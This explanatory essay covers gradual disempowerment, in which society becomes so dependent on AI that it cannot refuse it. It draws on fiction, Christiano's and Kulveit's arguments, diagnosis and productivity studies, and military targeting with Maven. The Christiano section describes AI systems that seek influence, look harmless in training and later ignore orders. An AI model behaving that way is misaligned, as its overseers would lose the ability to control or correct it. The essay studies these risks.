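# Could society come to depend on AI so deeply that it could no longer refuse it?

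## The scenario and where it comes from

Gradual disempowerment is a hypothetical process in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. People adopt each AI system because it helps them, without anyone seizing power, and after enough of these choices their society cannot run without AI and so cannot refuse it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), but writers have described something similar since 1863.

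### One hospital

Suppose a hospital in a town of 60,000 people buys an AI system to write up consultations, and doctors who used to spend their evenings on paperwork get home for dinner. A year later the hospital adds a system that reads scans. It finds tumours earlier than the radiologists did. Some patients live who would have died, and nobody on the board would consider giving the system up.

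Next the hospital brings in AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act on the world with little supervision. One manages the beds and staff rotas, another orders drugs, and another decides which emergency patients go first. A doctor must formally approve every triage decision, but there are forty of them on the screen, the agent is nearly always right, and overruling it means writing a justification for the insurer, so the doctor just clicks to approve. This is delegation, in which an AI system makes or carries out a decision that a person would otherwise make. It can be complete in practice long before the doctor's formal duties change.

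Ten years on, the hospital no longer trains radiologists. The few who remain look at an occasional odd case and have become slower and less sure. This is deskilling, the loss of an ability because a machine now does the task. The paper charts have gone, and so have the clerks who could run a ward from them. The radiologists, charts and clerks were part of the hospital's fallback, meaning the people, skills and equipment that would let it run without its AI systems. The hospital lost its fallback without anyone setting out to abolish it, because it cost money every year and nobody used it.

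Suppose the triage agent then starts sending frail old people home too early because the supplier has tuned it to minimize cost per recovered patient. Families complain. The board finds that returning to human triage would take several years, staff who do not exist and an insurance premium the hospital cannot pay, so it keeps the system and asks the supplier for an adjustment. The hospital has reached lock-in, a state in which an arrangement persists because leaving it has become too difficult or expensive, even if a better one exists.

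The AI in this scenario is never hostile and never malfunctions. The scenario is easier to describe for one hospital than for a whole society, but one hospital can usually borrow staff from the next town. A board that foresaw the problem could also have paid to keep its fallback. For the scenario to hold across society, much the same thing has to happen in banks, ministries, farms and armies at around the same time, leaving nowhere to borrow staff from.

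### The four links

The path depends on four claims, and it breaks if any one of them fails:

1. The benefits of AI, above all relief from work and disease, make people welcome it.
2. Decisions and authority pass to AI systems.
3. People lose the skills and the bargaining power they would need to take control back, and leaving becomes prohibitively costly.
4. No correction comes in time.

A correction, or corrective feedback, is a reaction that slows or reverses a trend, such as protest, law or a change in demand. The families' complaints were feedback of this kind, but they corrected very little because they came after the hospital had lost its alternatives.

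The bargaining power in the third link involves two kinds of influence that people have over institutions. Explicit influence is deliberate steering, such as voting or choosing what to buy. Implicit influence comes from a system's need for people's work, thought or compliance. Nurses who never strike still have some implicit influence because management knows they could. Citizens have it too, even without elections, when a government needs their taxes and military service. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence matters more, and that people overlook it because "we have never seen its absence". A state that AI systems can staff, fund and defend might keep holding elections but lose most of its practical reasons to care about the result.

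All versions of the scenario share the four links, but they differ in what happens to people afterwards. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose their share of influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they lose so much influence that they can no longer secure even basic needs, perhaps while the economy looks rich. The careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours allows in its profile *Gradual disempowerment* that some versions "could look like a utopia", with people flourishing under the management of benevolent AI systems.

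*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and no realistic means of restoring it will ever exist. The second condition is much harder to establish. A society could meet the first for decades, with its parliaments and courts still formally in charge, and then recover.

### How it differs from a takeover or a coup

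Most writing about AI catastrophe has concerned a sudden takeover, in which an AI system acquires aims that its makers did not intend, hides them, and then gains an irreversible advantage. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can also drift away from human interests gradually, even while each AI system does exactly what its owner specified. If they are right, techniques for making individual AI systems honest and obedient, which are the main defence against a takeover, would not be enough to prevent this.

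*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that this could happen without anyone intending it. A company has managers who set goals and can notice when they are losing control, but humanity has no such centre. Its goals emerge from billions of people and countless institutions acting on each other. Humanity can therefore lose control through an accumulation of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational for whoever made them, just as the hospital board made no obvious mistake at any single meeting.

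A seizure of power by a few people using AI is also a different danger, because those people seek control and end up with it. Kulveit and colleagues note that the existing debate often concentrates on this risk. They add that power could also pass to AI systems at the expense of people generally, because AI labour becomes too fast, too large and too complex for anyone to oversee. Owners and ministers would then lose control too.

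In practice the boundary is blurry. The sequence that 80,000 Hours describes begins with those who gain from AI, such as a financial firm whose AI trades better than its rivals' staff, or politicians whose AI advisers help them win elections. Company boards find only later that the share price plummets when they go against the AI's advice. A population that has lost its implicit influence would also be an easier target for a coup. The boundary with sudden catastrophe is also blurry. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has proposed an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many small AI-related harms weaken society until an event triggers an irreversible collapse.

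### Butler, Forster and Williamson

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer. He described machines as a new kingdom of life, shaped by human choice as animals are by natural selection, and said they would succeed man as ruler of the earth. He thought people would become to them "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off tame than wild. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about evolving machines, places Butler among at least three authors who wrote at length on the subject in the twenty years after 1860.

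Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and produce their young. Butler is describing implicit influence, and also saw that it would last only until machines could reproduce without help, which people have every interest in bringing about. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. If readers reply that this is impossible, Butler writes, their reply proves that "the mischief is already done". Much of the letter is a joke (one footnote concerns the vestigial organs of tobacco pipes), and the whole argument is an analogy. But Butler's test, whether people could still stop if they wanted to, is the relevant one for the third link. Butler later developed the theme in his novel *Erewhon*.

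*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) imagines a society that already depends completely on a machine. People live underground in identical small rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music, medicine and conversation at the touch of a button. They can still visit the surface with a respirator, but this is unfashionable and few want to, so when the authorities abolish respirators, almost everyone quietly accepts losing the fallback. People also lose their knowledge of how the Machine works. Each worker understands his own portion, but there is "not one who understood the monster as a whole".

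The story is clearest on the fourth link. When the music develops a fault, listeners complain to a committee, which promises to forward the complaint to another. Nobody repairs the fault, and in time people come to hear it as part of the tune. They get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater in the same way. By the time the beds fail to appear, the apparatus that repairs the Machine needs repair itself. The Machine stops and the people in the underground city die, although one character insists that others survive on the surface. Forster's central committee yields to pressures whose origin nobody knows, and no villain plans the decline. His rebel, Kuno, makes Butler's point less cheerfully. He says the Machine keeps people alive because it depends on them, and that "if it could work without us, it would let us die".

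The technology fails in Forster's story, but Jack Williamson asked what would happen if it worked perfectly. In *With Folded Hands* (*Astounding Science Fiction*, July 1947), small black robots arrive in a town under orders to serve and obey people and to guard them from harm. They offer every household a free trial. In exchange for their service they ask people to sign over their property, and most are glad to. Within days robots are serving in the drugstore and helping the police, and they plan to take over all driving because it is too dangerous for human beings. Underhill, who sells an older kind of robot, says he would rather run his own business. A robot tells him he has no choice, since "human enterprise is no longer necessary".

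In Writing Atlas' plot summary of *With Folded Hands*, the robots' inventor, who fled when he saw how miserable they had made people, builds a device to switch off their governing order, but it doesn't work. The robots treat his failing health, then tell Underhill that a brain tumour had caused the old man to believe he was their creator. The story illustrates the first two links very well. It fits the gradual path less well, because a single central brain controls every robot and the conquest takes very little time.

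These stories show three possibilities that later arguments tend to conflate: a dependence that people enjoy, one that ends in collapse, and one in which the technology works flawlessly and people cannot refuse it. None of the stories is evidence that anything similar will happen.

### Christiano's 2019 scenario

Scholars later took up the theme. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote about computers so enmeshed in an institution that the institution could no longer remove them. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed a slow erosion of humanity's core values, a kind of "whimper", among the ways humanity could fail. The version that shaped the current debate is Paul Christiano's March 2019 blog post, *What failure looks like*. Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, doubted that catastrophe would look like a malicious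 machine taking its creators by surprise. He described two other courses, "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang".

The whimper scenario starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. Reported crimes are easier to count than crimes prevented, and wealth on paper is easier to add up than the control over resources it really gives. Machine learning improves by trying huge numbers of strategies and keeping those that score well, so it speeds up the pursuit of measurable goals and widens the gap between them and the rest. Police forces end up producing a feeling of security, and companies increasingly profit by manipulating customers. For a while people notice the problems and patch the measures. Eventually the patching becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people automate it, and the automated system is itself optimized for a measurable target.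 States that try to slow the process fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile, people really are getting richer, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

In his "bang" scenario, Christiano argued that training might accidentally produce AI systems that seek influence, because such systems have good reason to perform well in training. Early on, they would make themselves useful and look harmless. The danger would come once society depended so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or natural disaster might then set off a cascade of failures. In a quieter version, military leaders issue an order one day and find that it is ignored.

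Christiano's post supports a slow loss of control much better than it supports a long, stable dependence. Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected in the comments that the post left readers imagining a future without robot armies. Christiano agreed that he had been unclear about the end state. He expected a forcible takeover perhaps within about a year of people losing the ability to steer, and he had dwelt on the slow phase because it was the last time anyone could have acted. Shulman thought even that phase was unstable, because people would use reasonably obedient AI to undo the damage if they had it and would quickly lose everything if they didn't. Christiano also wrote that his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe altogether.

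He returned to withdrawal in an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research. Once people have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI employees, he said, they face two problems if they want to go back: they have no other options, and the system could stop them. The first problem, dependence, would exist even if every AI system were perfectly docile, while the second is closer to a takeover.

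### The 2025 argument

Christiano described what happens if researchers fail to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even without that failure. In their account, economies, cultures and states do not inherently serve human interests. They do so tolerably well today because people steer them and because they cannot function without people. As AI becomes a more competitive substitute for human labour and thought in almost every role, both kinds of influence weaken, and incentives that already work against people face fewer checks. The three systems also affect one another, so losing influence in one makes it harder to keep in the others. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible and could end in extinction,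 since keeping humanity alive and well takes substantial resources that people might no longer command. They think it is still possible to intervene, but say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

This is an argument about incentives, supported by historical examples, and it contains no test of whether the process has begun. It also applies only if AI can outcompete people at nearly everything. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), appeared that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues.

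The idea has since reached a general audience. In October 2026, CBS News described it as possibly the hardest AI doom scenario to stop (*The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, 2026). 80,000 Hours lists it among the problems it thinks more people should study, but says it is very uncertain how likely any version is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues along with several similar accounts, including one by Krook that expects a "slow and irrevocable decline" of human autonomy. It says they all assume that AI progress will continue without interruption while human influence shrinks.

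## Why people and firms take AI up: relief from work and disease

People will not come to depend on AI unless they first want it. The best-known accounts of why they would want it come from the heads of two companies that sell it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, set out his hopes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed with *The Gentle Singularity* (2025).

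### The promise

Amodei expects "powerful AI", which he pictures as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that more than half of progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. Very few researchers make these discoveries. Often the same people make several, and often the discoveries come long after they were possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that progress is limited mainly by a shortage of talent, and that powerful AI could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. He doubts it could raise the rate a hundredfold, because cells take time to grow and some discoveries depend on others.

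Drugs must still go through years of human trials, but Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small effect takes a huge study. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. If AI produces drugs that plainly work, he thinks medicine could be transformed within a decade, even with a delay of about a year for each drug. He hopes his friends' children will grow up to think of disease as people now think of scurvy. He makes the same forecast for most mental illness and a more hesitant one for poverty.

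Altman's promise is broader and vaguer. He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. As robots build more robots and data centres build more data centres, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of electricity. He concedes that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but thinks the world will be getting rich so fast that people can consider policies they never could before.

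Both men have a commercial interest in these forecasts. Amodei calls his forecasts guesses, and his timeline starts only once powerful AI exists, so a disappointing drug trial today could not refute them. He also doesn't ask people to give up control. He thinks governments won't and shouldn't hand economic policy to an AI system, and he doesn't propose replacing judges. Society could still come to depend on AI this deeply if the forecasts come true late, provided AI brings enough relief, soon enough, that people keep accepting more of it.

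### Diagnosis

Some of the strongest evidence of such relief comes from a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and announced as *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The researchers turned 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 more typical emergency cases into diagnostic games. In each, a doctor or an AI system starts with a few lines about the patient, then chooses what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis.

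*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the setup. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the case file and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. If the player orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper generates a fictional but plausible result. A second model grades the final diagnosis, and each test adds to the player's total cost.

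Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of doctors. One member keeps the list of possible diagnoses, another argues against the leading one, and another looks for cheaper ways to get the same information. In one case from the 2025 version, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. An ordinary model working alone fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. The simulated panel asked about hand sanitizer and got the diagnosis right for $795.

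In the *Science* study, the system was right in 83% of the very hard cases, compared with 36% for doctors with textbooks and online references and 22% for doctors without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On the emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The headline of *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) therefore holds only for the comparison with doctors who worked without references on the very hard cases.

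The doctors were also at a disadvantage because they were generalists, who would normally refer a baffling patient to a specialist. EconoTimes points out that Microsoft did not test teams of specialists. Nobody in the original set of cases was healthy, so the researchers could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. The emergency cases only partly fix this, because all of those patients were ill enough for doctors to admit them. A real patient may also be frightened or lie, while the Gatekeeper answers from the file.

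Above all, a simulation cannot show whether anyone lives longer. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors who saw the same patients independently.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an April study in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel gave an OpenAI model the records of real emergency patients and graded its diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission. At triage, when doctors have the least information, the model was right or very nearly right in 67% of 76 cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The model worked from text alone, without scans, and did not treat anyone.

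Medical Economics, however, reports a study in which AI models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had complete information about the patient, but failed more than 80% of the time to produce a suitable differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor should still be considering. This matters because doctors rarely begin with complete information. This weakness may also help explain why Microsoft's system gains from having one member of its panel dedicated to maintaining that list.

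David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, was not involved in the April study but was impressed by it. He told TechSpot that the open question was how to bring such a model into clinical work "in ways that actually improve care". Still, a hospital board can feel pressure to adopt a system before anyone has shown that it helps patients live longer. Once the system reliably beats generalists in studies, a board that declines to use it will have to justify that decision after its doctors miss a cancer.

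### Drugs and driverless cars

Better diagnosis helps only where there is a treatment, and here Amodei's argument about trials can be compared with an actual trial. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the clearest human results for an AI-designed drug. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. The researchers gave the drug or a placebo to 71 people with a disease that progressively scars the lungs. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

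That is encouraging, because patients with this disease normally get worse. But the groups were tiny, the trial was short, and its main purpose was to check safety. Only a much larger and longer trial can show whether the drug works. AI shortened the search for the molecule, but patients must still wait for trials, so for now the hope that AI will bring cures depends much more on forecasts than the hope that it will improve diagnosis.

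Driverless cars have a longer record with the public. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from the insurer Swiss Re and the driverless-taxi company Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with no human at the wheel. The cars led to nine property damage claims and two injury claims. Human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have been expected to produce 78 and 26, so Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

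Insurance claims are a good measure because a company cannot easily avoid recording them. But Waymo's own staff helped write the comparison, it covers only a few American cities, and two injury claims are too few to estimate the percentage precisely. The comparison is also little use for estimating deaths, because Americans have only about one road death per 80 million miles driven. In a 1947 story by Jack Williamson, robots plan to end human driving because it is too dangerous. This was a joke about overprotective machines, but a city council could make the same argument seriously with figures like Waymo's.

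### Wide use, modest gains

Altman wrote in 2025 that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. Alphabet said a month later that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. These counts show that people welcome AI, but they are poor evidence of dependence, since someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week counts as much as someone who cannot do their job without it.

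Firms have taken up AI less uniformly. In the United States, the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, finds that use is heaviest in information, finance and professional services, and lightest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants.

If AI were already relieving people of a great deal of work, output per hour should be rising quickly. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Much of AI's visible contribution to growth has come from spending on data centres rather than from people getting more done with AI. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an earlier estimate by Furman that data centres and related investment made up roughly 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025.

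Economists disagree partly because they use two measures of productivity. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.5% a year in the United States during the 2010s, roughly half the rate of the boom from 1995 to 2004 (Syverson, 2026, *Understanding AI and Productivity*). Total factor productivity measures how much output the economy gets from all its inputs together, including machines and buildings. A firm that buys every employee a faster computer may raise its labour productivity without raising its total factor productivity.

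Labour productivity and total factor productivity have recently diverged. Researchers at the Federal Reserve read this as a sign that individuals are working faster but the workforce as a whole has not clearly become more efficient, according to Fortune (2026). CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* uses a version of total factor productivity that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. This measure grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%.

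Optimists explain the delay in productivity gains with a "J-curve": firms adopting a major technology first spend heavily on retraining and reorganising, which adds little to measured output, and the gains arrive later. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that the economy is moving into the harvest phase of this curve, when the gains appear. The theory would fit the history of computers, but it's hard to test early on, because a technology that will eventually raise output can look the same for years as one that never will.

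Furman's judgement weakens the first link less than it might seem to. A firm can profit from AI by taking customers from a rival, without any gain to the economy as a whole. People can also value an easier day that no statistic records. And if firms adopt AI mainly because they fear falling behind, adoption can far outpace any general benefit.

### How a benefit becomes a pressure

At first, using AI is a good personal choice. A worker who drafts reports with AI finishes at four instead of six. Her manager notices and soon sets the team's deadlines on the assumption that everyone drafts this way. She now writes more reports and finishes at six again. She has lost most of the benefit, but without AI she would miss every deadline. The doctors in the hospital example, who got home for dinner once AI took over their paperwork, will keep that benefit only as long as management doesn't fill the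 time with more patients.

Altman describes the same change approvingly. People are amazed by each new ability, then get used to it, and "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", the minimum needed to take part. He expects abilities to rise as fast as expectations, so that everybody ends up with better things. He may well be right about living standards, but the change also means that people who preferred the old arrangement can no longer have it on the same terms.

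Staying out of AI gets harder as others adopt it. Suppose most hospitals in a region use AI to read scans. Insurers set their premiums by those hospitals' error rates, equipment makers stop supporting older machines, and young radiologists train at hospitals that use AI. The last hospital without it then pays more for insurance and struggles to recruit, even though its own work is no worse and no law or threat has pushed it to change. Amodei worries about people who decline AI's benefits, which he calls the "opt out" problem, and he suspects it will "peter out over time". In the scenario, as fewer people opt out, there are fewer left who could show everyone else that living without AI is still possible.

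The pressure to adopt AI does not always succeed. Customers may pay extra for a human, as they do for handmade furniture, and a profession may insist on its own standards. Whether these preferences survive depends largely on how hard firms compete and what they compete on.

### Two firms that drop human review

An example from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, shows how competition can push two firms into an outcome neither wants. Both firms sell AI readings of medical scans and employ people to check the readings before they go out. Each must decide whether to keep this review. The numbers are invented and could be millions of dollars a year.

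| | Firm B keeps review | Firm B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps review** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| **Firm A drops review** | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

A firm that drops review alone can cut its price and take customers from the other firm, so it earns 14. If both drop review, neither gains customers. They pass the savings on in lower prices and both pay for more mistakes, so each earns 8.

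Firm A earns 4 more by dropping human review, whatever firm B does. If B keeps review, A earns 14 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If B drops review, A earns 8 by dropping it and 4 by keeping it. B faces the same payoffs, so both firms drop review, even if their managers sincerely believe in it. Each then earns 8, though each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

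Suppose a law imposes a liability charge of 5 on any firm without human review, for the harm it risks. A firm that drops review alone then earns 14 minus 5, or 9, which is less than the 10 it earns if both firms keep review. If its rival has also dropped review, it earns 8 minus 5, or 3, which is less than the 4 it would earn by keeping review. Keeping review is now better whatever the other firm does, so both keep it and earn 10, up from 8 without the law, and neither pays the charge. Any charge above 4 would have the same effect, but with a charge of 3, both firms would still drop review and pay the charge.

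The most important assumption behind this result is that both firms are worse off if both drop review. If the AI became so accurate that review caught almost no errors, both might earn 12 without it. The firms would then not be trapped, and the only question would be whether patients had lost anything.

The example also has the firms choose once, without seeing each other's decision. Real competitors meet year after year. If each can see whether the other still reviews its scans, each can promise to keep review for as long as the other does. A firm that breaks this promise earns 14 for one year and 8 a year from then on, instead of 10 every year. With these numbers, the arrangement can hold if each firm values next year's earnings at least two thirds as much as this year's. It is harder to sustain when dozens of firms compete, or when a firm close to bankruptcy cares only about this year.

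The charge must also be certain. If regulators catch only half the firms that drop review, the charge must exceed 8 to have the same effect on a firm that considers its chance of being caught. The example also assumes that a firm can restore review whenever it likes, which the hospital could not do after its radiologists had left.

Finally, the law has to reach both firms. Suppose B is abroad and doesn't pay the charge. B then drops review whatever A does. A does best to obey the law and keep review, which earns it 4 rather than 3, while B earns 14. With no law, A would have earned 8, so it has good reason to lobby against the charge or move abroad itself.

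## How decisions and authority pass to AI systems

The two firms in the scan example could only keep human review or drop it. Most institutions hand over decisions in a series of smaller steps, illustrated here with the hospital.

| Arrangement | What the person still does | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives advice | Decides, and can ignore the advice | A radiologist reads a scan, then looks at the AI's opinion |
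| The advice becomes the default | Must step in to change it | The report opens with the AI's finding already filled in |
| AI acts after approval | Accepts or refuses each action | A doctor clicks to approve a triage decision |
| AI acts and reports afterwards | Sets limits, reads reports, intervenes | An agent orders drugs and a pharmacist sees a weekly summary |
| AI has an office, money or legal standing | Whatever the law leaves to people | An agent owns shares in the hospital or sits on its board |

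A hospital can use several of these arrangements at once, and it can also go back down the ladder.

### Advice and defaults

A person who asks for advice chooses the question and can ask someone else. In August 2025, Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson said he often used ChatGPT and similar services for a second opinion. Swedish critics objected, but he was still making the decisions. It is less clear who is deciding when users of Anthropic's Claude send its drafts of personal messages word for word, as the company's researchers found some do.

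People tend to follow advice by default when it is usually right and reaches them before they have formed a view. A hospital can resist this by having radiologists record their own reading of a scan before they see the AI system's, but that takes time, and the hospital bought the system to save time.

Poland's job centres show how strong a default can be. From 2014 they used a program that scored unemployed people and sorted them into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that clerks were short of time and feared having to justify themselves to supervisors. The software was crude by today's standards, so its quality can't explain why they deferred to it. Even so, Poland's constitutional court ruled against part of the scheme in 2018, and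 the government abolished the scheme the next year.

European data protection law restricts important decisions that rest solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily, even though the lender formally decides whether to make the loan.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors got sound advice on every case. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases.

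The doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was about 23 percentage points. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically.

Experience only partly protects people from following an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found that very experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the AI suggested the right category and 46% when it suggested the wrong one. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

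Both experiments were small, and no patient's health was at stake. They also included far more errors than a hospital would tolerate in a product it bought. Rarer errors would do less harm in total, but a doctor who has seen the system get 200 cases right in a row has less reason to check the next one.

Accepting the AI's output can still be the right policy. If doctors are usually mistaken when they overrule the AI, patients do better when doctors overrule it less often. This is the best argument for giving AI more authority, and it gets stronger as AI improves. Its weakness is that a flaw in a widely used system can affect patients at every hospital that uses it, far more people than one doctor's blind spot would affect.

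### Approval at speed: the Maven system

When there are many decisions to approve, approving each one can become a brief step, as with the Maven Smart System, the American military's targeting software. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can ask for a list of one kind of target, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. The software proposes which unit should strike and with what weapons, and after the strike it can use damage reports to produce a new list within minutes. Officers once had to consult eight or nine systems to do this work, but they can now choose a target and order the attack by clicking on a screen.

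The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the AI system Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds or less on average. Human officers supposedly review every target before anyone orders a strike, but Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House fears that approval could become "a mere formality". Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the time for review is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

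The 86 seconds are an average interval between strikes, so we can't infer from them how long anyone spent on a target. Seven officers working in parallel around the clock could have given each of 1,000 targets ten minutes, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war. But in ten minutes an officer can do little more than read the file the software assembled. Checking whether the file is true might mean finding new images or the analyst who last studied the site.

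Commanders have strong reasons to accept this. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI had cut tasks from hours or days to seconds. It also reports that threat warnings now reach American aircrews in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that in an arms race, failing to adopt a faster system can look irresponsible. Each army is then in much the same position as the two scan firms, except that armies have no regulator above them that can impose a charge.

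Suppliers have done little to slow the military's adoption of AI either. Klare reports that the Pentagon barred Anthropic, whose Claude model had been part of Maven, after the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Other companies, including OpenAI, took over its role. In March the Pentagon made Maven a formal "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

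One person's refusal can still matter enormously. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Procedure required Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov to alert his leaders, but he distrusted the system and declared a false alarm. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether military AI will leave room for such disobedience, and suggest that rival states might do well to insist on human control of each other's weapons. But Petrov had a single extraordinary alarm to judge, while an officer reviewing hundreds of routine proposals has no obvious reason to stop at any particular one.

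### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the dead at 156, including 120 children, though other counts are as high as 175. American officials have told reporters that the United States was responsible. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late November.

*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's account of the inquiry, based on officials familiar with it. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images had shown a playground and separate entrances years before the strike. Some analysts noticed, but the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard base.

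People disagree about whether software was at fault. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that it was, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). In March, officials told the *New York Times* that the cause was probably "human error in wartime". The law professor Rebecca Crootof also holds the military responsible. Her *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) lists the strike alongside American attacks that killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in Afghanistan in 2021. Mistakes like this happened before the military used AI on this scale.

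Bloomberg's sources, however, named heavy reliance on AI and compressed timelines among the causes. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Retired American general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision.

That people failed to correct a record, that the software turned it into a proposed target, and that a person approved the target can all be true. The approval is very little evidence that the person exercised judgment, because its purpose is to catch errors like this one.

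Automation bias may not be the main explanation. Three sources told CNN that alerts in the targeting platform flagged intelligence as out of date and in need of rechecking, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If that is right, officials saved time both by accepting the software's target and by disregarding its warnings, and a better model would not have fixed this.

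Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that the military has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This could well prevent another Minab, but it also means that AI now does part of the checking as well as part of the targeting.

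### Agents that buy, pay and manage

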